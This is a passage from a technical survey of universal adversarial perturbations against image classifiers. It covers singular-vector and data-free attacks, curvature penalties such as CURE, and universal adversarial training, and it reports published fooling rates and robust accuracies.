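The assumption that images are uniformly distributed fails. In a ball of radius 50,000 with this many dimensions, half the volume lies within 0.23 of the surface, so uniformly distributed images would typically be 0.23 from the boundary. The measured distances are about 50 or more. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and a picture drawn uniformly from that space looks like television static.

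Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that a density of images that stays above some positive minimum throughout the region would be enough. This would hardly help with photographs, whose density is practically zero almost everywhere. They tested 10,000 points drawn uniformly from a ball, so they checked the formula but not the assumption. The version published in 2023 omits the theorem but still mentions the result in its conclusion.

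### Singular vectors of a layer's Jacobian

Photographs do have shared sensitive directions, and several attacks compute them from a network's derivatives or weights. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the direction that most disturbs a hidden layer. Let h(x) be the layer's output and J(x) its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel value. For a small v,

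h(x + v) − h(x) ≈ J(x)v

They choose v to maximise the total disturbance over a batch of images:

Σ ‖J(xᵢ)v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖_p = ξ

If p and q are both 2, the solution is the leading singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking all the Jacobians. If a single score replaces the hidden layer, J(x) is the gradient, and the solution is the top eigenvector of the gradients' second-moment matrix. Dohmatob and colleagues present their eigenvector theorem as justifying this attack, but the theorem covers only this single-score case, not the hidden layers that Khrulkov and Oseledets used.

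With an ℓ∞ budget, their algorithm repeats the update

v ← ξ sign( Jᵀψ(Jv) )

where J is the stacked matrix and ψ raises the size of each entry to the power q − 1 and keeps its sign. Every pixel value therefore changes by exactly ξ. For one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the stacked matrix would fill about 30 terabytes. The algorithm never builds it, because automatic differentiation supplies the products with J and Jᵀ directly.

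With 64 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the best layers gave fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. On VGG-19, 16 images gave 56%. Khrulkov and Oseledets also ran the original algorithm with 128 images, which took about ten minutes and gave a fooling rate of roughly 20%. They estimate that their own method needs about a minute to reach 60% with 32 images.

The structure of a ReLU network may explain why so few images suffice. At any image, the Jacobian of a layer is a product of the weight matrices up to that layer, with some rows set to zero where a ReLU is off. The weight matrices are the same for every image, so the Jacobians differ only in which rows are zero. Fewer of these differences can build up over fewer layers, which is consistent with Khrulkov and Oseledets's finding that layers near the input tended to give better perturbations.

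However, a larger disturbance doesn't guarantee a higher fooling rate. In VGG-19, the layer with the best perturbation had a singular value of 785, while another layer with a value of 3,064 gave a fooling rate of only 52%. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values track vulnerability across networks, with VGG-19 above VGG-16 and both above ResNet-50. But for the four layers they list for each VGG network, VGG-16 has the larger values and the lower best fooling rate.

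The perturbation from VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than either network's own perturbation did. The VGG-19 perturbation looks like a pattern of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that it disrupts the edge detection that all these networks learn. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) builds on their approach with sparse perturbations, which leave most pixels unchanged.

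### Directions from the weights alone

If the shared weights make a direction universal, an attacker might not need photographs. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, compute the leading singular vector of each convolutional or other linear layer, which is the input that the layer amplifies most. They adjust v so that, as it passes through the network, the disturbance reaching each layer lines up with that layer's vector. They use an artificial image, such as a plain colour range or random noise, instead of real data.

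They justify this with a bound on the whole network. ReLU and max pooling never enlarge a disturbance, so the network can amplify one by at most the product of its layers' largest singular values. The actual amplification may be smaller, because the disturbance that one layer amplifies most may not produce the output that the next layer amplifies most. The bound doesn't hold as stated for ResNets, which add a block's input to its output. If the block multiplies its input by 0.5, the sum is 1.5 times the input.

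The method nevertheless works well on some networks. The table compares its ImageNet fooling rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 10 with those of Cosine-UAP, an earlier attack that Yan and Tian also ran without real images. The middle column gives the rates when the attacker knows only the first half of the network.

| Network | Yan and Tian | Yan and Tian, first half only | Cosine-UAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
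| AlexNet | 94.0% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| VGG-16 | 93.4% | 67.1% | 89.5% |
| VGG-19 | 92.3% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.5% | – | 65.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4% | 56.2% | 87.6% |

Yan and Tian say in their abstract that knowing only half the layers lowers the fooling rate by 4%. That matches the results for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but on VGG-16 the rate falls by 26 percentage points. The rate also depends on the artificial image. On VGG-16, it was 93.4% with the plain colour range, 86.0% with Gaussian noise and 80.4% with uniform noise, so the perturbation's direction doesn't depend on the weights alone.

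Data-free attacks don't have to use singular vectors. Lee and colleagues' method uses none, and they report that its average fooling rate on ImageNet is substantially higher than that of earlier data-free attacks.

### Directions from the gradients' second moments

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* derives the second-moment method from a smoothness condition much like the one in the margin theorem. Let qᵢ be the gradient of the loss at sample i, after averaging the loss over a little random noise to smooth it. Moving a distance a along a unit vector u then raises the loss by at least

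a(u·qᵢ) − La²/2

Setting a = (u·qᵢ)/L maximizes the guaranteed rise, which is then (u·qᵢ)²/(2L). The average of this guarantee over the samples is largest when u is the top eigenvector of the matrix (1/N) Σ qᵢqᵢᵀ. Because a can differ between samples and may be negative, this result, like the margin theorem for a line, justifies a shared direction but not a single perturbation with a fixed sign.

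The paper also bounds the error from using a finite sample. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, but the constants are large. If the gap between the two largest eigenvalues is a tenth of the largest possible squared gradient length, the bound for signals with 121 entries requires about 2.9 million samples to bring the eigenvector within 6° of the true one with 95% probability. With the same relative gap, it requires about 5.2 million for ImageNet images, which have over a thousand times as many dimensions.

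In practice, far fewer seem to be enough, since the experiments used 50 batches. The experiments tested neural networks that correct errors in radio signals, with perturbations a thousandth as long as the signal. At the lowest noise level, one decoder, ECCT, failed on one message in 2,200 for a polar code with 64-bit codewords. Random perturbations raised this to one in 1,700, a universal perturbation found by iterative gradient steps to one in 360, and the top eigenvector to one in 150. A second decoder, CrossMPT, tested on a different code, failed on one message in 50,000 without a perturbation, one in 9,800 with random perturbations, one in 640 with the gradient-step perturbation, and one in 340 with the eigenvector. The eigenvector did more damage than the iterative search in both cases, so the search had not found the best perturbation within its budget. The paper did not test the method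 on images.

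## Reducing curvature to gain robustness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues end their 2017 paper by proposing a defence. They write that to build a robust classifier, it is key to "suppress this subspace of shared positive directions", meaning the curved subspace S_c, and suggest that a penalty during training might do this. S_c contains many different universal perturbations, so a network that learns to resist some of them is still vulnerable to the others. Without the shared curvature, the theorem would no longer guarantee any of them.

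They left the method to future work, and "suppress" could mean at least three things: flattening the boundary only along the directions in S_c, flattening it in every direction, or deleting the S_c components from each image before classifying it.

### Three ways to suppress shared directions

Flattening only the shared directions stays closest to the theorem, which requires positive curvature along most directions of a single subspace. Training could penalise

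max(0, tᵀHt / ‖∇F(z)‖₂)²

averaged over random tangent directions t from S_c and over boundary points z near the training images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that most of a universal perturbation's energy (its squared length) lies in the shared directions of high curvature, so a penalty there would be well aimed. It would also be expensive. Each z takes a run of DeepFool, and S_c changes as the weights change, so training would have to keep recomputing it. Otherwise, the network could become flat along the old shared directions and curved along new ones.

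Flattening every direction avoids the need to find S_c, but it constrains the network far more than the theorem requires. It also can't remove universal perturbations entirely, because the flat-boundary theorem guarantees a universal direction even for a linear classifier, which has no curvature.

In principle, deleting the input's components in S_c needs no retraining. If P is the projection onto S_c, the classifier receives x − Px instead of x. Adding any v from S_c then has no effect, because subtracting the projection removes v, and the boundaries of the combined system are exactly parallel to S_c. But an attacker can still look for universal perturbations outside S_c, and the classifier loses any useful information in the deleted components. Mummadi and colleagues describe a less drastic defence by Akhtar and colleagues, who put a small network in front of the classifier to detect and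 correct for a universal perturbation.

A year later, three of the five researchers took the second course, working with Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi et al., 2018) introduced a training penalty called CURE. It flattens the loss surface (the graph of the network's loss as a function of the input) rather than the decision boundary.

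### Why they chose the loss surface

The idea came from adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has just perturbed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, already trained on CIFAR-10, for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on images perturbed by DeepFool. They computed the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at 100 test images. The few large eigenvalues had become much smaller, and slices of the decision boundary looked flatter and lay further from the images.

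Flattening the loss also narrowed the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under the one-step attack FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, it classified 61.0% correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. When the loss is nearly linear around an image, the first gradient gives nearly the worst perturbation, so further steps add little.

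The flattening could be a by-product of adversarial training rather than the cause of a network's robustness. So the researchers penalised curvature directly, without training on perturbed images, and checked whether robustness followed.

### Deriving the penalty

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at image x, and let H now stand for its d × d Hessian at x, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d and unit eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d. The natural measure of total curvature is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. To compute it without building H, draw a vector z whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. Then

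‖Hz‖₂² = Σ λᵢ² (uᵢ·z)²

Each (uᵢ·z)² averages 1, so the average of ‖Hz‖₂² is exactly Σ λᵢ². As with the boundary's curvature, two gradients give the product:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

Averaging over many random z for every image would be slow, and most of the effort would go into directions that are already flat. CURE instead uses a single direction that tends to be highly curved, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1:

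z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖₂

Training then minimises

ℓ(x) + γ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

where γ sets the weight of the penalty and absorbs the factor 1/h². In words, the gradient should hardly change over a step of length h.

The researchers set the step length h to 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They give pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where this step would change each value by only 0.03. They probably meant a scale from 0 to 1, where the same step is equivalent to a change of about 7 out of 255, close to the attack budget of 8. The length matters because a very short step would usually cross none of a ReLU network's creases.

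Squaring the eigenvalues penalises negative curvature as much as positive. Because the penalty uses only one z per image, it ignores any curved direction perpendicular to z. Curvature still fell in other directions. An estimate of Σ λᵢ² from 100 random directions per image decreased throughout training, and the final eigenvalues closely resembled those after adversarial training.

### The theorem behind CURE

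Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem about a two-class classifier whose loss is quadratic near x:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

where g is the gradient at x. The label changes when the loss reaches a threshold, which is log 2 for the usual logarithmic loss. Let c be the gap between that threshold and ℓ(x), let ν ≥ 0 be the largest eigenvalue of H, and let u be its unit eigenvector. The length D of the minimal perturbation then satisfies

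(‖g‖₂/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1) ≤ D ≤ (|g·u|/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

For the lower bound, a step of length a raises the loss by at most ‖g‖₂a + ½νa². The label can't change until this amount reaches c, so setting it equal to c and solving for a gives the bound. For the upper bound, a step of length a along u, in whichever direction raises the loss, raises it by |g·u|a + ½νa². The label has changed by the time this increase reaches c.

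The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along the most curved direction. With ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1 in arbitrary units, the distance is then (√(1 + 2ν) − 1)/ν, which falls from 1 with no curvature to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. If the gradient points elsewhere, this value is only the lower bound:

| ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, g·u = 0.43 | Upper bound, g·u = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
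| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.33 | none |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the average measured overlap was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

The theorem holds g and c fixed, but training changes both. It also concerns the curvature of the loss, whereas the curved-boundary theorem concerns the curvature of the decision boundary. In the case where D falls from 1 to 0.33, if ν is the only nonzero eigenvalue, the loss depends only on how far the image moves along g. The boundary is then a flat plane at every value of ν, and increasing ν only moves it closer to the image.

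Sideways steps, for which g·u = 0, matter more for universal perturbations and have an upper bound of √(2c/ν). Dividing this bound by c/‖g‖₂, the distance a linear loss would give, yields √(2/κ), where κ = νc/‖g‖₂². This is the second term of the corrected curved-boundary bound. The two theorems describe the same effect only in this case.

A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, but its loss can still be curved. If it has two classes and gives the wrong one probability p, its logarithmic loss has curvature p(1 − p)‖w‖₂² along the weight vector w, so CURE would penalise it too.

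### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs to normally trained networks. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The figures for adversarial training come from an earlier paper by Madry and colleagues.

| Network and measure | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
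| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE gave ResNet-18 most of the robustness of adversarial training and slightly higher clean accuracy. On the larger WideResNet, it did worse than adversarial training on both measures. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4% with a budget of 12, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. The researchers suggest the shortfall comes either from effects beyond second order or from poor choices of γ and h.

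These results are good evidence that a flatter loss contributes to robustness, since the networks never trained on perturbed images. They are weaker evidence that curvature is the whole cause, because a network can also reduce the penalty by making its gradients smaller. By the theorem, smaller gradients increase D if c stays the same, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of lower curvature.

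At the time, CURE required less computation than adversarial training. Its penalty needs two backward passes (gradient calculations) per update, whereas a strong attack needs about ten, and adversarial training usually starts from scratch. Even so, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), a paper on stabilising explanations of which pixels influenced a prediction, found that explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower than normal.

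### Checking for masked gradients

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without moving the boundary away from the images. CURE should be checked for this because it changes gradients directly. If a network becomes so confident that its loss is almost zero all around x, both gradients in the penalty vanish, and so does the penalty, although the boundary may be as close to x as before.

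Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the WideResNet with more steps of PGD, which should lower robust accuracy if the network merely slows the attack down. Accuracy was 41.4% after 20 steps and 41.1% after both 40 and 100. They also tried SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs rather than using the ones that training altered. If the true gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have done better than PGD, but it left accuracy higher, at 44.5%. It did find stronger perturbations for a few individual images.

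A later, harder test lowered the figure only a little. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists CURE at 38.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It labels the network ResNet-18, but the clean accuracy of 83.11% matches the WideResNet. On the same leaderboard, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks kept only 0.26% and Manifold Regularization only 1.35%.

An older approach penalises first derivatives instead of second derivatives. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) penalises the sum of the squared entries of the network's Jacobian and relates this sum to the distance to the decision boundary and to the boundary's curvature. The evidence for this approach is weaker because the paper tests it against DeepFool, FGSM and JSMA, which are all weaker attacks than AutoAttack.

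### What CURE says about universal perturbations

All these attacks choose a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not measure a universal fooling rate, and they cite neither of the earlier papers on universal perturbations. They also did not compute S_c before and after training, so we can't tell from their results whether shared curvature fell more or less than the rest of the curvature.

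Image-specific robustness limits how well universal perturbations can work, because a universal perturbation can't fool more images than the best image-specific attack of the same size. If AutoAttack's robust accuracy of 38.50% is correct, no universal perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 8 can fool the WideResNet on more than 61.5% of CIFAR-10 images, and the true maximum could be far lower.

Even a low universal fooling rate would not show that flattening the shared directions caused the robustness, because CURE also moves the boundary further from the images, which by itself forces a universal perturbation to be longer. A direct test of the 2017 proposal would compare a network trained with a curvature penalty only in S_c to one trained with an equal penalty in a random subspace, and check that the typical distance to the boundary was the same in both.

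The choice of z further weakens the link, because universal perturbations exploit curvature in directions nearly perpendicular to r(x), while z lies fairly close to the gradient. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, the angle between z and the gradient would be about 37°. CURE doesn't target the shared curved directions, but it may still reduce curvature along some of them, because Fawzi and colleagues found in their companion study that minimal perturbations lie partly within the span of those directions.

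### Curvature control in later training methods

Researchers now use curvature mainly to keep one-step adversarial training from failing. This training is fast, but accuracy under PGD can suddenly fall to almost zero while accuracy under the one-step attack rises. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) describes the loss surface bending around the training images shortly before this collapse. Methods such as GradAlign and ELLE prevent the collapse with penalties that keep the loss close to linear.

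SORA measures the bending with the angle between two gradients, g at the start of the attack and another after a step of length α along v. For small steps,

1 − cos(angle) ≈ ½ α² ‖(Hv)⊥‖₂² / ‖g‖₂²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to g. This is close to CURE's penalty, with two useful differences. Dividing by ‖g‖₂² means that a network can't improve the measure just by shrinking its gradients. Dropping the part along g means that a two-class linear classifier scores zero, as it should if the aim is to detect bending. Adversarial training computes both gradients anyway, so the measure costs almost nothing. In one run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. SORA uses it to adjust the attack's step size, not as a penalty.

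Another approach changes the activation function, the nonlinear function between layers. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) cite CURE's theorem as motivation and compare activations by their largest second derivative. With SiLU, a smooth function with low curvature, ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.2% on training images and 48.9% on test images. With ReLU, it was 82.5% and 49.3%. SiLU therefore narrowed the gap by lowering training accuracy, while test accuracy also fell slightly. ReLU also did better, by 51.1% to 49.4%, when the checkpoint was chosen by validation accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SiLU did improve test accuracy at the end of training, to 24.3% from 18.8% with ReLU.

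Reducing the curvature of the activations too far can lower robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the maximum second derivative from 1 to 50 and found the highest robust accuracy between 4 and 10. They attribute the decline below 4 to networks too limited to fit the task. By their formula, SiLU's value is 0.5, well below the best range, which fits its lower peak in the earlier study. However, they trained each setting only once, and their explanation concerns the loss as a function of the weights rather than the input.

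Researchers still propose new penalties on input curvature, but test them on small problems. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, penalises the growth of successively higher derivatives and tests the method on handwritten digits and a two-dimensional toy dataset. The method produced flatter networks with better-calibrated confidence and about the same accuracy as SAM, which seeks flat minima in weight space.

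### Comparison with the strongest defences

Curvature penalties alone are far behind the best defences. In an April 2026 copy of its CIFAR-10 ranking for an ℓ∞ budget of 8, RobustBench placed CURE 87th:

| Defence | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading network (WideResNet-94-16, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss (WideResNet-34-10, 2024) | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| Local linearisation (WideResNet-40-8, 2019) | 86.28% | 52.84% |
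| Standard adversarial training (WideResNet-34-10, 2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CURE | 83.11% | 38.50% |

The leading network is much larger than CURE's and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, so the 35-percentage-point difference isn't due to the training method alone. The network in the second row is a fairer comparison because it is close to CURE's in size and used no extra images, and it is still almost 19 points ahead. Local linearisation, which also encourages a nearly linear loss, beat CURE by 14 points the year CURE appeared at a conference.

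No network had beaten the record by mid-2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same network first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models in this category, all from 2018 to 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. It names a different network as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench lists a stronger attack that reduces that figure to 73.10%.

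CURE also loses more clean accuracy than most robust models. Bunzel reports 96.0% for a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, 12.9 points above CURE. The average loss was 7.9 points among the robust models that Bunzel could match with a normally trained network of exactly the same design.

The leaderboard doesn't test universal perturbations, but its scores again give an upper bound on how often they can fool a network. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8, a universal perturbation could fool the leading network on at most about 26% of images, compared with 61.5% for CURE.

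## Training against universal perturbations

CURE flattens a network's loss without using universal perturbations. A more direct defence is to add universal perturbations to the training images while keeping the correct labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in 2016, with little success. Later methods did much better by recomputing the perturbation throughout training.

### The first attempt

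The 2016 experiment further trained VGG-F, which a universal perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 had fooled on 93.7% of ImageNet validation images. The researchers computed ten universal perturbations and trained the network for five more epochs, giving each training image a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten at random. For each image, they scaled the perturbation, without changing its direction, to the smallest size that fooled the network, because this led to less overfitting than adding it unscaled.

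They then ran their algorithm again on the fine-tuned network, and the new perturbation fooled it on 76.2% of validation images. A second round, with ten new perturbations and another five epochs, raised that rate to 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. The error rate on clean images rose slightly, though they give no figure.

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the failure to the curved subspace, S_c, which contains other directions that can replace each one the network learns to resist. If S_c had 50 dimensions, ten perturbations would span at most ten of them, so a new random vector from S_c would have on average at least 80% of its squared length outside that span.

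This explains why one round wasn't enough, but not why more rounds didn't help. If each round had permanently removed ten directions, five rounds would have removed all of a 50-dimensional subspace. Either S_c has many more than 50 dimensions, or training creates new shared directions, or the network loses its resistance to earlier perturbations. The last is plausible because the second round used only the new pool, so nothing in it preserved resistance to the first pool.

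### Keeping every earlier perturbation

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that guards against forgetting. The method treats training as a game between a classifier, which is trained to lower the average loss, and a "conman", which picks one perturbation for the whole dataset to raise that loss.

Their method approximates fictitious play, an algorithm from game theory in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. The conman looks for a perturbation that works against all past classifiers, and the classifier trains on all past perturbations. Storing a perturbation takes no more memory than storing one image, but storing every past network would be expensive. Pérolat and colleagues therefore train a single network to stand in for the average of the past ones. Each round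 has two steps:

1. Train the network for several thousand steps on the clean images and on copies with each stored perturbation.
2. Compute a new universal perturbation for the current network by signed gradient steps, and store it.

The average over past classifiers gives older perturbations more weight. In the tenth round, the paper's formula gives clean images 36% of the weight, the first perturbation 18% and the ninth 1%. The network therefore keeps training against early perturbations but adapts slowly to new ones.

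The ℓ∞ budgets were 16 on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and 24 on ImageNet. Each test used the newest perturbation, before the network had trained on it. The results appear as graphs without exact accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the method had slightly lower accuracy on clean images than ordinary training, but higher accuracy under attack than either ordinary or image-specific adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack nearly matched clean accuracy.

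Image-specific adversarial training gave no robustness in the CIFAR-10 test. Pérolat and colleagues found this surprising and attributed it to the large perturbation budget. In later experiments on the same dataset, described below, the same kind of training was very effective against universal perturbations, even large ones.

### One perturbation, updated with the weights

Pérolat and colleagues considered it infeasible to compute a new universal perturbation for every training batch. Shafahi and colleagues avoided the problem by never starting again. Their universal adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

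min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ξ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ + v)

where the sum runs over all N training images. In image-specific adversarial training, the maximum is inside the sum, so every image gets its own perturbation. Here it is outside, and one v has to raise the average loss over the whole dataset.

Training keeps a single v and alternates between two updates on each batch:

1. Add v to the images and change the weights to lower the loss.
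2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's average loss with respect to v, and set v ← P(v + ξ sign(g)).

One step per batch is enough because v carries over to the next batch, so its progress accumulates while the weights change only a little. Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether such a perturbation can adapt fast enough as the weights change. A step size equal to the whole budget, ξ, helps it do so. If v starts at zero, each entry is always −ξ, 0 or ξ, and two consecutive batches whose gradients have the same sign for that entry determine its value, whatever it was before. The perturbation therefore adapts quickly, but it depends mostly on the last few batches rather than the whole dataset.

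The number of backward passes per batch is a simple measure of how much computation each method needs. Ordinary training needs one pass, universal adversarial training needs two (one for the weights and one for the perturbation v), and image-specific training with seven attack steps needs eight. A faster version of the universal method computes both gradients in the same backward pass, so it needs almost no more computation than ordinary training.

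Shafahi and colleagues tested each trained network with universal perturbations computed for that network. The ℓ∞ budget was 8 for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and 10 for AlexNet on ImageNet.

| Network and training | Backward passes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, image-specific | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% |
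| CIFAR-10, universal | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, universal, cheaper version | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 1 | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| AlexNet, universal | 2 | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| AlexNet, universal, cheaper version | 1 | 48.4% | 28.3% |

This is a far larger gain than in the 2016 experiment, although the networks and measures differ. The version that takes less compute loses more accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-101, a larger ImageNet network, Shafahi and colleagues report 7.2% accuracy under attack after ordinary training and 74.4% after universal training, but they don't give the clean accuracy of the universally trained network.

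### One perturbation for each group of images

Mummadi and colleagues propose a compromise called shared adversarial training. They split each batch into groups of s images and compute a new perturbation for each group with a few steps of PGD. With s = 1, this is ordinary image-specific adversarial training. Larger groups make the perturbations closer to universal and require about the same amount of computation.

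The training loss is an upper bound on the universal risk, which is the average loss under the worst universal perturbation. Any universal perturbation v could also be used for every group, so choosing the worst perturbation for each group separately gives an average loss at least as high. The same reasoning applies to image-specific attacks.

The same reasoning shows that the bound gets tighter as groups get larger. When two groups merge, the worst perturbation for the merged group was already available to each half, so splitting them again can only raise the loss. If R(s) is the risk with groups of s images, then

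image-specific risk = R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ universal risk

These inequalities assume that the attack finds the worst perturbation for each group. PGD only approximates it, so the loss computed in training can fall below the true bound.

The balanced two-class linear classifier shows how quickly the gap closes. Suppose every image lies within the budget of the boundary, half on each side, and the groups are random. The best perturbation for a group fools whichever side has more images in it:

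| Images per group | Average share fooled |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 8 | 64% |
| 64 | 55% |
| Whole dataset | 50% |

Most of the change comes from the first few doublings. In preliminary experiments, Mummadi and colleagues similarly found that increasing s helped a lot at first but made little difference beyond 64.

They also cap each image's loss at about 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.2 for the correct label. Shafahi and colleagues' attack uses a cap of 9.

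Instead of accuracy at a fixed budget, Mummadi and colleagues report the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which a universal attack causes 75% error. These are some of their results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where every defended network gave perturbed images 70% of the weight in training:

| Images per group | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Budget for 75% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | – | 93.3% | 14.9 |
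| 1 | 14 | 78.8% | 54.0 |
| 8 | 14 | 85.7% | 45.1 |
| 64 | 14 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 89.1% | 42.1 |

At the same training budget, smaller groups give more universal robustness but lower clean accuracy. Larger groups make training easier, so the network can be trained at a higher budget for a similar loss of clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues estimate that at equal clean accuracy, groups of 64 raise the required budget by about 5 compared with image-specific training. The last two rows differ by only 2, and the measurements are noisy because they use 512 test images and an imperfect search. For instance, with half the weight on perturbed images, raising the training budget from 10 to 14 lowered the measured robustness from 38.1 to 37.6.

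They also trained a wide ResNet on 200 ImageNet classes. With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 77.6% and a perturbation needed a budget of 8.4 to cause 75% error. Training with groups of 32 raised that budget to 15 with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and to 25.6 with clean accuracy at 72.7%. At about 75% clean accuracy, groups of 32 and image-specific training gave similar budgets, 19.7 and 20.2. Groups did better at higher robustness. At a budget of 28.9, clean accuracy was 70.0% with groups of 32 and 66.7% with image-specific training.

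Mummadi and colleagues also reran the two earlier defences on CIFAR-10. Both the 2016 fine-tuning and the game-playing method gave a worse trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than any group size, including one. They were also much slower, at 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per epoch compared with 189. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the game-playing method, because Mummadi and colleagues trained it on perturbations from the original DeepFool-based algorithm but tested it with a gradient attack, whereas Pérolat and colleagues had used gradient steps in training. Groups of 64 still beat it when the test used the DeepFool-based attack.

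### Whether the shared subspace shrinks or moves

A trained network could resist its old universal perturbations because S_c has shrunk or because S_c has moved. To tell which, one could compute S_c before and after training and test the trained network on random vectors of the same norm from each subspace. If S_c has only moved, vectors from the new subspace should fool the network and vectors from the old one should not. If S_c has shrunk, or the boundary has become flatter along it, vectors from neither subspace should fool the network.

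None of these training papers includes that measurement, but Mummadi and colleagues call for a related one. Earlier work linked the directions of universal vulnerability to the directions a network relies on to classify clean images, and Mummadi and colleagues want researchers to re-examine this link in defended networks.

The attack results give some indirect evidence of whether training only moved the vulnerability. In the 2016 experiment, training seems to have at least partly moved it, because new perturbations with the same budget still fooled at least 76% of images. Universal adversarial training must have done more than that, because a new attack lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by less than two points. If useful shared directions remained within the budget, the attack failed to find them.

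The boundary moving away from the images can't explain all of this. Shafahi and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network with a different optimiser for v. Its accuracy was 94.3% on clean images, 91.6% under a universal attack and only 2.6% under an image-specific attack with the same budget. The boundary was therefore still close enough for an attack within that budget to push almost every image across it, but no single perturbation they found did this to many images. This suggests that training made the vulnerable directions differ more from image to image, though it doesn't show whether the normal vectors or the curvature changed.

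The new perturbations also look different. Shafahi and colleagues found that perturbations for universally trained networks had little of the geometric structure seen in perturbations for ordinary networks. When Mummadi and colleagues raised the budget until the attack succeeded, the perturbations for their more robust CIFAR-10 networks became structured and even object-like. On the ImageNet subset, the undefended network gave nearly all perturbed images the same wrong label, while the defended networks spread their predictions over many more classes. These results are consistent with a weaker shared vulnerability, but they don't measure S_c.

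### Certified training

An attack gives only an upper limit on a network's accuracy under the worst universal perturbation, while verification gives a lower limit by proving that no allowed perturbation can reduce accuracy below it.

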